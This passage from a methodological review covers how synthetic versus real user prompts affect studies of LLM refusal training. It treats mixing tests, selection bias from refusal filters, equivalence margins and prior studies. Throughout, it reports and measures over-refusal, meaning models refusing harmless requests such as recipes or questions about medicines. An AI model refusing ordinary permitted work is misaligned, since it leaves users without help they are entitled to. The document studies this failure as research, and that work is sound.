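Innocent words can become shortcuts too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts. Harmless requests that models refused had hidden states closer to those of the leftover wording than requests that models answered did. If every harmful training prompt asks for a "step-by-step guide", a model could start refusing requests for recipes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in safety answers can also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even if the openings don't contain a refusal.

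A classifier that sees only each prompt's words, the earlier check for topic, also works for keywords, as long as both halves of each matched pair stay together in its training or test data. Accuracy well above 50% means that a model could succeed by keyword, though not that it does. To find out, the researcher needs harmful prompts in plain wording and harmless ones in alarming wording. Suppose a fine-tuned model has these refusal rates:

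| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 30% |
| Harmless | 50% | 2% |

In the full table, harm raises the refusal rate by 34 points on average (40 with alarming wording and 28 with plain), and alarming wording raises it by 54. A set with only alarming harmful prompts and plain harmless ones would combine these effects into a gap of 88 points, which researchers would naturally attribute to the model recognising harm.

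### Missing context

Generated prompts often use overt wording because a generator that must produce a harmful request in one sentence has to state the purpose in that sentence, while a user can reveal it in an earlier message. Models trained on generated prompts therefore get few examples of requests whose meaning depends on who is asking or on what came before.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues try to supply the context before writing the prompt. They give a language model a web page and have it invent a user with a reason for asking, then write what that person would ask. From an article about thyroid tests, it invented a medical researcher who wanted to design a better test. The team compared samples of 10,000 prompts from this and other synthetic sets. Theirs had the highest Vendi score, which rises with the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. It also did well on complexity, which a Llama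 model rated by giving each prompt one point for each of seven criteria it met, such as being specific or requiring problem-solving.

But complex prompts aren't necessarily realistic. On the same scale, only about 29,000 of the 690,000 collected instructions, or 4%, received all seven points. The team chose those 29,000 as models for its generator, so the generator learnt from unusually demanding requests. The team also kept only the first message of each conversation. Few of the method's prompts are harmful because it aims at useful instructions, so its value for research on refusal is still untested.

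Generating harmful prompts from invented users makes them hard to label. Suppose the invented user is a jealous ex-partner, and the resulting prompt is "How do I find out which devices are logged in to an account?" The invented user has a harmful purpose, but the model receives only a common security question. If the researcher labels the prompt harmful, a model that answers it is marked as failing even though it had no way to detect the purpose. The label should come from people who see exactly what the model receives.

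Generated conversations, such as those in *Beyond Binary Labels*, can supply the missing history, but this helps only if the history affects what the last message means. A researcher can check this by having annotators label the last message with and without the earlier ones. If the labels never change, the conversations are effectively single prompts with extra text in front. A useful set would include pairs of conversations that end with the same message but need different answers because of what came before.

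### Prompts chosen by a model's refusals

Zheng and colleagues dropped every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5-turbo refused. Models tend to wrongly refuse the same kinds of question, so this filter removed questions that other models were also likely to refuse, which determined part of the result in advance.

Suppose a researcher starts with 120 harmless questions. GPT-3.5-turbo refuses 20 of them, and the model under study refuses 18, including 14 of the same ones, so its over-refusal rate is 15%. After the filter removes the questions GPT-3.5-turbo refused, 100 remain and the model under study refuses 4 of them, a rate of 4%. Fine-tuning that eliminated over-refusal could then lower the measured rate by only 4 points, and fine-tuning that made the model refuse more borderline questions might show no effect, because most of those questions are gone. If the model under study were GPT-3.5-turbo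 itself, its measured rate would be close to zero regardless of its true rate.

The eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely refused the harmless questions when given no safety instruction. The filter may help explain this, though the questions may also have been mild to begin with. The filter was imperfect because the team detected GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals by searching for set phrases. In each of six sample comparisons in *OR-Bench* (2024), a phrase search found slightly fewer refusals than GPT-4 did, by up to 5.5 points.

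*OR-Bench* has a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that other models are likely to refuse. The way these prompts are made therefore partly explains a high refusal rate on them, just as a refusal filter partly explains a low rate on the prompts that pass it.

Selection can also happen before the researcher sees any prompts. In *ToxiLab*, Google's Gemma refused to write any hate speech. A set of harmful prompts from a generator with safety training contains only those it did not refuse to write, which may be milder than the rest or concentrated in certain topics. Counting the generator's refusals in each category of harm shows where the gaps are. A generator without safety training, like the one Chu and colleagues used, can fill them.

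Selecting harmful prompts that a model answers can even make fine-tuning seem to work when it has no effect. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 harmful prompts half the time, at random. To leave room for improvement, a researcher tries each prompt once and keeps the roughly 100 that the model answered, so the measured refusal rate on these is 0%. If fine-tuning does nothing, the model will still refuse about half of them the next time, and the refusal rate will seem to have risen from 0% to about 50%. The researcher can avoid this by collecting new answers from the original model on the selected prompts, because its measured refusal rate will then also be about 50%.

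When a filter has already removed prompts, a researcher can calculate how much the removal could change the result. *JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds for a similar problem, in which one model declined to grade a quarter of the items on one task and another graded them all. In the example with 120 questions, the model refused 4 of the 100 that remained. Its over-refusal rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 3% (4 out of 120), if it would have answered all 20 dropped questions, to 20% (24 out of 120), if it would have refused them all. Researchers should keep the dropped questions, because running them gives the actual rate, which is 15%. It's better still to have people decide which questions are harmless before any model has answered them.

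## How to test whether real prompts change the result

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on synthetic prompts and finds that its refusal rate on harmful test prompts rises by 30 percentage points. To find out whether real prompts would have given the same result, the researcher can repeat the experiment with a growing share of real prompts while keeping the total number fixed, which is called a mixing test. Comparing the finding with someone else's study of real prompts is a poor substitute, because the two studies probably also differ in the model, the training answers and the way they count refusals.

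### State the claim and the margin

Before training anything, the researcher should write down whether the claim is that synthetic prompts reproduce the mechanism, the direction or the size of fine-tuning's effect, because each claim needs different evidence. A claim about mechanism requires measuring the mechanism itself on both kinds of prompt. For a claim about direction, it's enough to show that fine-tuning clearly raises refusals of real harmful prompts too. A claim that the effect is the same size also needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as the same result, because no experiment can show that two effects are exactly equal.

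Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a standard primer, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what difference would change a decision or still support the theory. If a developer would switch training sets for an improvement of 5 points in the refusal rate, a margin of 10 points is too wide. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7, which is useful because readers may disagree with the choice of 5.

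Passing a margin proves much less if the margin was set after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, but warns that these margins only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. Researchers in some areas still rarely state a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a numerical margin set beforehand.

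### Replace synthetic prompts instead of adding real ones

The researcher then builds training sets in which 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the prompts are real. Real prompts replace synthetic ones, so if the original experiment used 2,000 prompts, the 10% set contains 200 real prompts and 1,800 synthetic ones. Adding real prompts without removing synthetic ones would enlarge the dataset, which can change the result by itself.

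*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) shows how a larger training set can make synthetic data look more useful than it is. The task was to find names and other identifying details in veterinary notes so that a clinic could remove them. Adding synthetic notes to 1,249 real ones reduced the share of test notes with a missed detail from 6.32% to 4.02%, but it also made the training set more than nine times as large. When synthetic notes replaced real ones at a fixed total, the share with a missed detail rose steadily. With the number of training steps also held equal, a moderate mixture did about as well as repeating the real notes, so most of the apparent benefit came from training for longer. The task doesn't involve refusal, but a larger dataset would distort a mixing test in the same way.

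The number of training steps should therefore stay fixed too. Fixing the amount of text is harder, since logged prompts are often longer than synthetic ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% with the total fixed at 21 billion tokens, which makes sense when a model learns from every token. In supervised safety training, the model learns to produce only the answers, so it makes more sense to fix the number of prompts and report the number of answer tokens in each set.

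Real prompts should replace the same proportion of harmful and harmless synthetic prompts. If the researcher replaced only the harmful ones, every real prompt would be harmful, and the model could learn to refuse anything with a typing error. It also helps to build the sets cumulatively, so that the 25% set contains all the real prompts in the 10% set.

The test includes intermediate shares because the effect may not grow in proportion to the share of real prompts. When Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to ordinary training data, harmfulness started to fall with the first 100, so 200 real prompts among 2,000 could already make a difference. An effect can also appear only at high shares. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of examples that weaken refusals in a fixed set of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The model failed to refuse 11% of harmful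 test prompts when the share was 10%, and still only 15% when it was 50%. The failure rate then rose to 30% at a share of 70%, 72% at 90% and 94% at 100%. If the 50% and 100% models in a mixing test give different results, models at 75% and 90% are also worth training.

### Use the same source of answers in every arm

Each training prompt needs an answer, and the source of that answer usually depends on the kind of prompt. A logged prompt comes with the chatbot's original reply, while a synthetic prompt may come with a reply from the model that generated it. If the researcher keeps these replies, the training sets being compared will differ in their answers as well as their prompts.

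Changing only the answers can make a large difference. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open models with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts and varied only the source of the answers. In one arm, the model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the dispreferred one. In another, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model being trained wrote the dispreferred one. Llama 3.1 8B gave fully harmful answers to 16% of 100 AdvBench prompts after training on its own answers, and to 56% after training with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones. All six models were safest after training on their own answers, and the team found the same pattern with prompts from Anthropic's preference data. Scores on general tasks hardly differed.

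The cause is less clear. In the GPT-4o arm, the two answers in each pair came from different sources, so the model could learn to imitate GPT-4o's style without learning what makes an answer safe. The team found that a simple classifier could tell the preferred and dispreferred answers apart almost perfectly. But the obvious stylistic differences don't seem to explain the result. In a similar arm with preferred answers from the original dataset, matching answer lengths lowered the harmful share only from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%. The arms also differed in selection, because a reward model ranked the answers in only one of them. Whatever the cause, changing the answers to identical prompts moved the result by 40 points, more than the whole effect of fine-tuning in the example at the start of this section.

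The researcher should therefore discard the original answers and have one model write new ones for every arm, with the same instructions and the same checks. The model being trained is a natural choice. Harmless prompts need new answers too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) took about 5,000 mostly harmless prompts and replaced another source's answers with answers from the model they were training. Over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but they started checking the answers at the same time, so the change of source may not account for the whole drop.

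Two sets of answers can differ in variety even when the same author writes both. In a control experiment, *Safety Offset Learning* kept 1,000 training prompts the same and replaced their 1,000 different helpful answers with refusals. One version repeated a single refusal, and the other used 154 different ones. The model trained on the single refusal refused 100% of ordinary harmless requests, and the model trained on 154 refused 66.5%, compared with 3% before training. The control was supposed to isolate the effect of training on refusals, but the refusals were also far more repetitive than the helpful answers, and the paper reports the question as unresolved.

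A mixing test could have a similar problem. Short synthetic requests may all get the same stock refusal, while long logged ones get refusals that mention their details, so the refusals would become more varied as the share of real prompts grew. Counting the distinct refusals in each arm would reveal this. The researcher can then retrain the models trained on 0% and 100% real prompts, using refusals drawn at random from one large pool. These refusals won't fit their prompts as well, but any remaining difference between the models can't come from the refusals.

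Dropping prompts whose answers fail the check can also change the mix of prompts. López-Ávila's team lost 19.88% of its harmful prompts when it gave the model one attempt to refuse each and dropped the failures. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the loss to 0.20%. If real prompts fail more often than synthetic ones, a single attempt would remove the hardest real prompts, and the arms would no longer have the planned mixture. The researcher should retry the failures and report how many prompts of each kind are still missing.

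### Test every model on four sets of prompts

Each model needs four test sets: harmful synthetic prompts, harmless synthetic prompts, harmful real prompts and harmless real prompts. None of these prompts should appear in training, even reworded. The researcher also runs the original model on all four sets to measure what fine-tuning changed. If all the test prompts were synthetic, the model trained on synthetic prompts would have the advantage of familiar wording, and real training prompts could look useless even if they helped with real requests.

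The harmless sets are essential because a model can give fewer unsafe answers by refusing nearly everything. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average share of unsafe answers on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 0.02 to 0.74. If a mixing test used only harmful prompts, every arm could show the same drop in unsafe answers even if one refused 10% of harmless prompts and another refused 70%.

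The method for detecting refusals also has to stay the same, and it should work equally well on answers to both kinds of prompt. Changing the scoring rule alone can greatly change the result. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's replies to maths problems, measured accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. A list of refusal phrases might catch nearly every refusal of a one-line request but miss some that come at the end of a long reply. Reading 100 answers to each kind of prompt is a quick way to check for this.

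### Repeat the training over random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Safety for Whom?*, over-refusal differed by up to 8 points between two seeds. With one run per arm, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of real prompts.

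Each run should also use a different sample of prompts. Compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to shrink a model. When Singh drew a different sample from the same source, the better of two methods became the worse one in 5 of 8 comparisons. One sample of 200 real prompts could similarly make the 10% arm look better or worse than it usually would.

Five seeds per arm is reasonable if every arm uses the same five. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) did this when comparing training methods, and analysed the results with a hierarchical paired bootstrap. In a mixing test, this method randomly draws seeds and then test prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two arms. After thousands of draws, the spread of the differences gives an interval that includes chance variation from both seeds and prompts. Each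 draw uses the same seeds and prompts for both arms, so the effects of an unusual seed or prompt partly cancel out.

A model's answer to the same prompt can also change between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on 5–12% of prompts, even at a setting that should always choose the most probable token. Part of this variation came from the model that judged the answers. Averaging the results of several answers to each test prompt is therefore better than relying on one.

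### Add two diagnostic arms

If the 100% model behaves differently from the 0% model, two more training sets, each the same size as the others, can narrow down which properties of real prompts matter.

One training set contains real prompts chosen to match the synthetic ones in topic and length. If the synthetic set has 50 fraud requests of 10 to 15 words, the matched set does too. If the model trained on the matched set behaves like the 0% model, the difference probably came from what users ask about or how much they write. Matching may exclude most of the prompts in a log, so it is sensible to count the suitable ones before deciding the size of the training sets.

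The other set contains real prompts that a language model has rewritten in the synthetic format. A rambling message about a locked account might become "How do I get into someone else's email account?" If the model trained on these prompts behaves like the 0% model, the wording or format of real prompts is the likely cause of the difference.

Rewriting usually changes more than the researcher intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite texts so that a single feature changed, such as whether a film review was positive, and measured the effect on a reward model's score. The rewriting also altered length, tone and grammar. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of the chosen feature with the effect of better spelling. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time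 to restore the original feature, then compares the two rewritten versions, both of which have correct spelling.

A mixing test would rewrite each real prompt in the synthetic format, then rewrite the result in the style of a user, and train a model on each version. This method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the outcome equally whatever the format. Neither assumption is certain. If the rewriter drops a detail when it shortens a message, it can't restore that detail when it lengthens the message again, and the detail may be what made the request harmful. People should therefore relabel the rewritten prompts without seeing the originals.

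With these two arms there are seven training sets, or 35 training runs with five seeds each. The double rewrite adds another five.

### Calculate the source interaction

The source interaction is how much the measured effect of fine-tuning differs between synthetic and real prompts. In the invented example below, the model was trained only on synthetic prompts, and each of the four refusal rates comes from 400 separate harmful prompts.

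| Test prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Real | 35% | 57% | 22 points |

The interaction is

(70 − 40) − (57 − 35) = 8 points.

To see how uncertain this is, the researcher adds up p(1 − p)/n for the four cells, where p is the refusal rate and n is the number of prompts, and takes the square root:

√((0.240 + 0.210 + 0.2275 + 0.2451) / 400) ≈ 0.048.

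The standard error is therefore about 4.8 points, and the 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about −1.4 to 17.4. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the effects differ.

They don't show that the effects are equivalent either. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the data rule out an interaction of 5 or more, and the other whether they rule out one of −5 or less. Tomek and colleagues explain that passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval between −5 and 5. Here that interval runs from about 0.1 to 15.9, so it extends far beyond the margin. The result is inconclusive, and reporting it as "no significant difference between real and synthetic prompts" would mislead most readers.

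The effect on real prompts is 22 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 29, so fine-tuning clearly raised refusals of these prompts too.

An interaction can also be statistically detectable but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Paired tests detected a difference of at most 4.8 points for four models, but all twelve models in the analysis passed the equivalence test.

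To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, assuming that the true interaction is zero, the researcher needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.9226 / 0.05² ≈ 3,200

prompts per cell. The 0.9226 is the sum of the four terms under the square root, 1.645 comes from the 5% level of the tests, and 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing both. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give about 2,300 prompts. But with a true difference of zero, either test can fail by chance, and the probability of passing both would then be only about 60%. If the true interaction were 2 points instead of zero, the requirement would rise to about 6,300 prompts per cell, because less of the margin would be left.

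Scoring the same prompts before and after training lowers these numbers. Suppose that after training, 34% of the synthetic prompts switch from an answer to a refusal and 4% switch back, while 28% and 6% of the real ones do. The rates are the same as in the table, but what matters now is how many prompts switch. The term for each source is the share that switch minus the square of the net change:

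synthetic: 0.38 − 0.30² = 0.290
real: 0.34 − 0.22² = 0.292

Their sum, 0.582, replaces 0.9226 in the formula, and the requirement falls to about 2,000 prompts from each source, or 4,000 different prompts in total instead of almost 13,000. Singh found a larger reduction. Paired comparisons needed about 4.2 times fewer test items, because a compressed model gives mostly the same answers as the original. Safety fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers, so pairing helps less.

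Even 2,000 harmful logged prompts may be more than a researcher can find. With 400 prompts from each source, each scored twice, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about 11 points. It is better to calculate this margin before training 35 models, while the researcher can still look for more prompts or settle for a claim about direction.

These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. If the interaction also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of 4.8 in the first calculation would rise to 6.2 with one seed and 5.1 with five.

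### Reading the results

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern. The "0% model" was trained only on synthetic prompts and the "100% model" only on real ones.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The 0% and 100% models perform alike, and the interaction is within the margin for harmful and harmless prompts | The synthetic result carries over to these real prompts |
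| The 0% model improves less on real test prompts than on synthetic ones, but the 100% model improves equally on both | What the model learns from synthetic prompts only partly extends to real ones |
| Every model improves less on real test prompts, whatever its training set | The real prompts are harder, or more of their labels are wrong |
| The 100% model differs from the 0% model, and the model trained on matched real prompts resembles the 0% model | Topic or length causes the difference |
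| The 100% model differs from the 0% model, and the model trained on rewritten prompts resembles the 0% model | Wording or format causes the difference |
| The 100% model differs from the 0% model, and both diagnostic models resemble the 100% model | Something that neither arm changed, such as wrong labels or the kind of help users want |
| Refusals of real prompts rise about equally for harmful and harmless ones | The model refuses more of everything and hasn't become better at recognising harm |
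| The interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | The test is inconclusive and needs more prompts or seeds |

If both diagnostic models resemble the 0% model, the first explanation to check is length, because rewriting a long message as a single sentence also shortens it. As with any claim of equivalence, a model resembles the 0% model only if the interval for the difference between them falls inside the margin. Comparing two fine-tuned models on the same prompts takes less data than estimating the interaction, as long as the models mostly agree. If they disagree on 12% of the prompts, about 410 prompts are enough for a margin of 5 points.

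### How the test itself can go wrong

Wrong labels shrink the measured effect of fine-tuning, so if they are more common among the real prompts, they can create an apparent interaction between prompt source and fine-tuning where none exists. Near-duplicates in either source make the interval too narrow, so the formulas should use the effective number of prompts rather than the raw count.

Rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for change. Suppose refusals rise from 90% to 98% on synthetic prompts and from 50% to 70% on real ones. In percentage points, the effect is larger on real prompts (20 against 8). In odds, the ratio of refusals to answers, it is larger on synthetic prompts, where the odds rise more than fivefold, from 9 to 49, while on real prompts they little more than double. Both scales are valid but support opposite conclusions, so the researcher should choose one in advance and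 publish all four rates. Better still, the researcher can choose synthetic and real test prompts that the original model refuses about equally often, then base all measurements on new answers to them.

Poor record-keeping can also remove the advantage of pairing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 test items but didn't link each item's results across conditions, so its equivalence test used the averages of three runs. A file that lists every prompt with its source, arm, seed and outcome prevents this and lets others repeat the analysis with a different margin.

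Finally, the design produces many comparisons. Five shares and two kinds of test prompt, harmful and harmless, give ten interactions, not counting the diagnostic arms. If all ten true interactions are zero, each still has a 5% chance of appearing to differ from zero, and a researcher who tests all ten has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The researcher should therefore name the main comparison when stating the claim. For a study that trained only on synthetic prompts, this is the interaction for the 0% model on harmful prompts. Over-refusal is a second result with its own margin.

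## What happened when researchers swapped or mixed the prompts

Seven studies swapped, removed or rewrote part of their data and measured what changed. Most compared one researcher-made set with another, and some changed the answers as well as the prompts. None tested mixing by training a model to refuse with a growing share of logged user prompts in a dataset of fixed size. The studies still give some evidence about which results depend on where the data came from.

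### Swapping the training prompts

Zheng and colleagues came closest to a clean swap, but they trained a safety instruction rather than the model's weights. A model turns each token of an instruction into a list of numbers before processing it. The team started with the numbers for an ordinary instruction and adjusted them directly.

The prompts affect this training twice. The team first ran its 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions through a model, with and without safety instructions, and sampled 20 answers to each. From these it found the direction in the hidden states along which refusals become more frequent. It then adjusted the instruction so that harmful questions moved along this direction and harmless ones moved the opposite way. For a harmful question, the main part of the training minimises

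−log σ(f(new) − f(old)),

where f(old) and f(new) are the question's refusal scores under the original and the adjusted instruction, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as the new score rises above the old one. For a harmless question, the two scores trade places.

For the swap, the team replaced the 100 synthetic harmful questions with 100 prompts from AdvBench in both steps, and kept the synthetic harmless questions. It then tested the instructions on MaliciousInstruct, whose 100 harmful prompts were in neither training set, and on 100 ordinary instructions. For the ordinary ones, GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether the model's answer was better than one from an older OpenAI model. These are the averages for eight models:

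| Instruction | Compliance with harmful prompts | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Trained with synthetic harmful prompts | 1.6% | 63.5% |
| Trained with AdvBench harmful prompts | 1.6% | 59.0% |

After training on either set, the eight models together complied with 13 of 800 prompts. Four of the models had almost no room to improve, since they complied with at most 2 of the 100 prompts under the original instruction. The other four complied with 72 of 400 prompts before training and 9 of 400 afterwards, with either set. A rough 90% interval for the difference in average compliance is 1 percentage point either way, which would fall within most reasonable equivalence margins. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because all eight models were tested on the same 100 prompts.

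The win rate averaged 4.5 points lower with AdvBench. It was lower for six of the eight models, but CodeLlama's drop from 51% to 37% accounts for more than a third of the total. Treating the eight models as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.4 points for the average drop. Several of the models are closely related, so this interval is also only approximate.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the format of the prompts caused this result. AdvBench prompts are commands, while the harmless prompts were still questions, so training could partly have pushed commands in general towards refusal, including the many ordinary requests that are commands. If this is right, the result reflects the mismatch in format more than the new source of prompts. Replacing the harmless questions with harmless commands would test this explanation. Comparing refusal rates on harmless questions would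 also test it, but the team published that rate only for the version trained on synthetic prompts.

The experiment supports the claim that an effect has the same direction with both sets of prompts, and about the same size for compliance. But AdvBench is a benchmark with no user data, so the result can't be extended to logged prompts. A researcher who looked only at compliance would also have missed the drop in the win rate.

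How well training on synthetic prompts carried over to other prompts also depended on the training method. Using the same 200 questions, the team trained another version of the instruction with a more conventional method that makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. Compliance on AdvBench fell from 10.3% to 6.8% with this method, and to 1.4% with the method based on hidden states. If a model trained on synthetic prompts does badly on other prompts, the training method may therefore be part of the cause.

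*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, seems at first to offer a better test because it compares "real" and synthetic safety data by fine-tuning models on them. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions and 8,000 safety examples. In one version, all the safety examples came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, some written as jailbreaks. In two others, the team replaced half of the safety examples with synthetic ones.

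One of the synthetic sets was ordinary safety data generated by a language model. The team built the other with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for safety-related features that the existing data rarely or never activated, had a language model write prompts from descriptions of those features, and kept only the prompts that activated them.

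| Safety data (8,000 examples) | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| Half WildJailbreak, half ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| Half WildJailbreak, half feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Every row is synthetic, because GPT-4 wrote the WildJailbreak prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers. The test prompts also came from WildJailbreak. This is a comparison of recipes for synthetic data, so it has no bearing on any of the three claims about replacing real prompts.

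Even as a comparison of recipes, the result is imprecise. All the error rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. If the test was that size, the 90% interval for the 0.25-point difference between the first two rows runs from about −5 to 5 points. Pairing the two models' results on the same prompts would narrow the interval somewhat, but the published table gives only totals.

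Accuracy here is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The 6-point gain from the targeted data comes entirely from a 14-point drop in refusals of harmless prompts, while slightly more attacks succeeded. A developer who cared mainly about attacks would have no reason to prefer the targeted data. Some of the 14-point drop may also be due to chance. When the team used more WildJailbreak data and no synthetic data, refusals of harmless prompts rose to 43.0% with 40,000 examples and then fell to 21.5% with 120,000. Because results vary this much when only the amount of data changes, researchers would need to repeat the training with several random seeds before attributing the 14-point drop to the recipe.

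The feature method could still help in an actual test of mixed prompts. A researcher could run logged and synthetic prompts through the same autoencoder and list the features that only the logged prompts activate. Those features might show what the synthetic set lacks, though a feature can be active without affecting refusal.

### Changing the answers as well

Fang and colleagues compared a developer's own safety data with data the model generated for itself. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks, such as maths problems and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data. The direct comparison covers only OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public.

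The team produced the synthetic prompts by asking each model to repeat a request it had refused on one of 38 topics, such as theft or privacy. The team then filtered out odd, repetitive and off-topic results and had the model answer the rest. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, flagged an answer as unsafe, the team told the model to refuse and used the refusal instead.

The table shows what percentage of answers to harmful test prompts were unsafe after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks. AEGIS, like BeaverTails, is a publicly available safety dataset.

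| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| AEGIS | 2.53% | 3.62% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% |
| Developer's original data | 0.60% | Not available |
| Generated by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For OLMo 2, the generated data did slightly better than the original on all five tasks. This supports the team's claim that the generated data can replace the original, but OLMo 2 is a weak test. It gave unsafe answers to about 0.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 0.95% after fine-tuning without safety data, so there was an increase of only about a third of a percentage point to prevent. Mistral, whose rate rose from about 37% to 46%, would have been a much harder test, but its developer hasn't released the original data.

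The measurement also favours the generated data. The team used WildGuard both to choose which training answers to replace and to score the finished models, so the generated data had already been checked with the same tool. The team measured only unsafe answers and accuracy on the ordinary tasks, so a model that had started to refuse harmless questions, such as ones about medicines or locks, could have scored just as well.

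The comparison changes prompts and answers together. Fang and colleagues separate the two in their theoretical argument, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(original data ‖ synthetic data) = D(original prompts ‖ synthetic prompts) + average D(original answers ‖ synthetic answers).

The last term compares the answers each source would give to the same prompt, averaged over the original prompts. Synthetic data can therefore be a poor replacement because its prompts differ from the originals, its answers to the same prompts differ, or both.

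The team argues that both terms are small. For the prompts, its evidence is MAUVE, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The generated prompts scored 0.455 against OLMo 2's original ones, while three public datasets scored between 0.252 and 0.316. The team calls the difference between the generated and original prompts "minimal", but 0.455 is a long way from 1, and scoring higher than the public datasets doesn't make the difference minimal.

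An experiment on Llama 3 suggests that the answers in the training data matter more than the prompts. After training on the unfiltered generated data, the model gave unsafe answers 5.91% of the time, hardly better than with no safety data. Filtering the prompts left the figure between 5.72% and 6.24%. Dropping the examples with unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, while replacing those answers with refusals lowered it to 0.58%.

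BeaverTails contains many unsafe answers, and training on those would teach a model to comply. So although people wrote many of its questions, the BeaverTails row doesn't show that human-written prompts damage safety or that synthetic ones protect it. To find out whether the prompts contributed anything, a researcher would have to generate new answers to the BeaverTails questions with the model being trained, and replace the unsafe ones in the same way.

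Even a perfect match with OLMo 2's original data wouldn't show that synthetic prompts can replace prompts from users, because much of a developer's own data may also be synthetic.

The team also varied a "mixing ratio", meaning the share of safety data among the ordinary task data, not the share of real prompts among synthetic ones. More safety data didn't always help. For Llama 3 trained on grade-school maths, the share of unsafe answers to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.86% at a ratio of 10% to 8.07% at 30%. The team attributes this to noise from too much extra data.

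A change in composition might also explain it. The team wanted half of the safety examples to be difficult ones, meaning prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, which it then replaced, but only if it had enough of them. At a ratio of 30%, the maths run needed about 2,150 safety examples, including 1,075 difficult ones. The team generated 38 × 512 = 19,456 prompts per model before filtering, and typically fewer than 10% of the answers were unsafe, so it may have run out of difficult examples and used easy ones instead. A mixing test can have the same problem if one kind of real prompt runs out when the share of real prompts is high. Reporting the composition of every training set would reveal this.

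In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned models on the same general questions and changed only the answers. The models complied with harmful questions more after fine-tuning on human answers than on synthetic ones. One possible reason is that the models that wrote the synthetic answers had been through safety training, and fine-tuning on their answers passed on some of its effect. Whatever the reason, a test that mixed real and synthetic prompts but kept each prompt's original answer could show the same difference even if the real prompts had no effect.

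### Rewriting real posts

Chu and colleagues tested models without training them, giving them harmless tasks, such as translation, to carry out on generated harmful texts. To check whether real texts would have given different results, they took 200 posts from the online forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged as harmful and had "uncensored" models rewrite them, keeping the meaning as close as possible. The classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The team then gave these 184 pairs of posts and rewrites to nine models, with nine tasks each, and counted how many of the nine responses were harmful.

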